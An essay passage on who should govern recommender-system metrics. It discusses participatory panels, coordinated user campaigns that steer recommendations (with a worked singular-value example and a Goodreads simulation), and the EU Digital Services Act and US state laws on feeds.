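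People who know a metric can also exploit it. Burke and colleagues cite the history of search engine spam and note that platforms may deliberately hide from providers how their systems work. They regard it as an open question how to share results with providers without helping them cheat. A panel could see the details under a confidentiality agreement, but a songwriter on the panel would then know more than her competitors. It would be safer to publish the metric's purpose and keep secret which lists the evaluators will sample.

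The most common practical complaint is that participation takes too much time. "When I say participatory, I mean two hours," one of Delgado's interviewees admitted. The same person added that full participation would mean people coming to the office to make every decision, leaving them no life of their own. Delgado and colleagues call this a straw man. Authority doesn't require constant attendance, since shareholders can remove a board without sitting in on its meetings. A panel could approve the metrics and limits once a year and meet again only if a test fails.

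A short, cheap consultation can still be worse than none if the company uses it mainly for publicity, which critics call "participation-washing". Delgado and colleagues warn that token participation can replace more meaningful participation. They recommend specifying, for each project, how much decision-making power participants will have. Outsiders could then check whether participants ever used that power, for example by asking the company to name a release it wanted but the panel stopped.

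The remaining worry is that expertise will count for too little. Designers know, for instance, that a test on 2,000 pupils will miss small effects. Ekstrand and colleagues don't want them to become "stenographers" who write down other people's designs. Designers would argue their case like everybody else, without making the final decision. But whoever explains the options can influence the choice, so a panel with real authority would need a statistician who doesn't work for the company.

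### What starting small leaves open

Ekstrand and colleagues propose addressing the problem of scale by starting with small systems for well-defined uses. Designers of a reading service for one school district can meet with teachers, parents and pupils together, and the service may not need to sell advertising. They expect global designs to emerge later as "amalgamations" of many local ones.

It is unclear who would combine the metrics that different communities design. Suppose 200 communities each design a metric for a platform with a billion users. If the company's staff combine them, the staff regain the authority that the process was meant to share. If each community runs its own version of the feed instead, nobody is responsible for effects that cross between feeds, such as a rumour that starts in one and spreads to the others.

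A council of 500 randomly chosen users could hold the authority, with each member representing two million people. It couldn't review every change at a company that runs as many experiments as Spotify, but it could set the metrics and margins and leave routine launches to staff, much as Spotify's management does with its own teams. Small projects can help work out how such a council should deliberate, but they can't show whether a large company would accept its veto, because a project such as a school reading service has far less money at stake.

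### Steering a recommender without permission

People who have no say over a recommender can still influence it through what they click on. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of platforms with recommenders and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to change what other people saw. Some users do this in organised groups. On TikTok, for example, readers have campaigned to boost marginalised authors they believe the algorithm suppresses.

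Fedorova and colleagues use game theory to work out when such a campaign succeeds. Their recommender can learn only the strong patterns in a table of users' ratings. Suppose 100 readers like only a popular book and four like only a niche one, and each of these ratings is 1. The strength of a pattern, called its singular value, is √100 = 10 for the popular book and √4 = 2 for the niche one. If the recommender ignores any pattern with a strength of 3 or less, it never learns what the four readers like and recommends the popular book to them too.

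Now suppose some of the 100 give the niche book a rating of 0.5, although they have no interest in it.

| Readers who join the campaign | Strength of the weaker pattern | What the four niche readers get |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | The popular book |
| 20 | 2.81 | The popular book |
| 40 | 3.09 | The niche book |
| 100 | 1.78 | The popular book |

Twenty participants are too few. With 40, the four readers get the book they want, and the other 100 still get the popular one because they rated it higher. The campaign fails again if everybody joins, because interest in the niche book then looks like part of liking the popular one rather than a separate taste. Success therefore depends on coordination as well as numbers. Fedorova and colleagues provide a procedure for calculating a rating that works, but it requires estimating other people's preferences and the recommender's limits.

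Fedorova and colleagues also simulated a campaign with data from the book site Goodreads. They trained a language model to recommend books for young adults using 85,238 readers' records, then retrained it after altering the records as if 80% of the fans of popular books had promoted ten niche authors. When popular books were the alternatives, the original model recommended a book by Allan Stratton, one of the ten, to two of the 21 test readers who had actually chosen it. After retraining on the milder versions of the campaign, the model recommended it to all 21. Overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2%. The test groups were small, with 10 to 26 readers per author, and no real campaign is likely to recruit 80% of mainstream readers. They expect smaller campaigns to work too but didn't test any.

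In this model, the platform benefits from the campaign because its recommendations become more accurate and the 40 campaigners add 20 points of engagement, which it can sell to advertisers. The platform therefore has little reason to stop the campaign and no reason to give the campaigners a say. The campaign can push one book up the rankings, but it doesn't change what the recommender optimises, and readers who like other niche books gain nothing. Anyone could use the same method, including a network of fake accounts promoting a scam, and there is no procedure for people who object.

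### Rights to information, to a choice and to a say

Laws can give people rights that don't depend on a company's goodwill. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users rights to information about recommenders and to some choice between them, but hardly any say over the recommenders' metrics.

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires most online platforms to explain the "main parameters" of their recommenders in plain language in their terms and conditions, along with any options for changing them. According to the copy of the law in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the explanation must include the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. *The effect of the Digital Services Act (DSA) on recommender systems* (2021) describes an earlier draft that would also have required platforms to disclose the objective of the optimisation and the relative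 weight of each parameter. The final version doesn't require them to mention every parameter, as the law firm Freshfields points out in *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*. A platform could probably comply by explaining that replies count heavily because they show interest, without publishing numbers like those X released in August 2026.

Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal data. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, users should be able to switch directly from the screen where the recommendations appear. In *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), the EU's General Court rejected Amazon's request to exempt its online shop from this duty. The right helps users who dislike their own feeds, but it gives them no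 influence over how the company evaluates either version. It also doesn't help songwriters, whose income depends on other people's feeds.

US state laws also deal mainly with choice, mostly for children. New York and California passed laws in 2024 that require a parent's consent before a platform shows a minor an "addictive feed", roughly one based on the user's personal data. A 2025 Virginia law limits users under 16 to one hour a day on each social media app unless a parent changes the limit. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, has challenged the California and Virginia laws in court. None of the three laws lets users or creators help choose a metric.

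The DSA goes further by giving public authorities some power over the objective itself. Under Articles 34 and 35, the largest platforms must assess the risks their recommenders create and take reasonable measures to reduce them. Independent auditors check compliance every year. Regulators can demand data on how a platform tests its recommender, and approved researchers, including some from civil society organisations, can request data to study these risks.

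The European Commission has begun to use these powers. On 6 November 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the law because the more someone interacts with one type of video, the more of it the "For You" feed recommends. This can harm people when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. The Commission had already made two preliminary findings against TikTok that year, on addictive design and on the protection of minors, according to Isola's *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026). In July, it made one against Meta over the design of Instagram and Facebook, according to NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026).

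Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". The maximum fine is 6% of the worldwide turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. If ByteDance reached the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025, the maximum would be about $11 billion, enough to affect a launch decision. If the Commission confirms its findings, TikTok will have to satisfy a regulator as well as meet its own metrics.

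Users and creators still wouldn't make these decisions. The DSA comes closest to giving them a say in a recital, which explains the law's purpose but isn't binding by itself. The recital encourages the largest platforms to involve representatives of users and affected groups, where appropriate, when they assess risks and design measures against those risks. The platforms judge when this is appropriate, and they don't have to follow the advice they receive.
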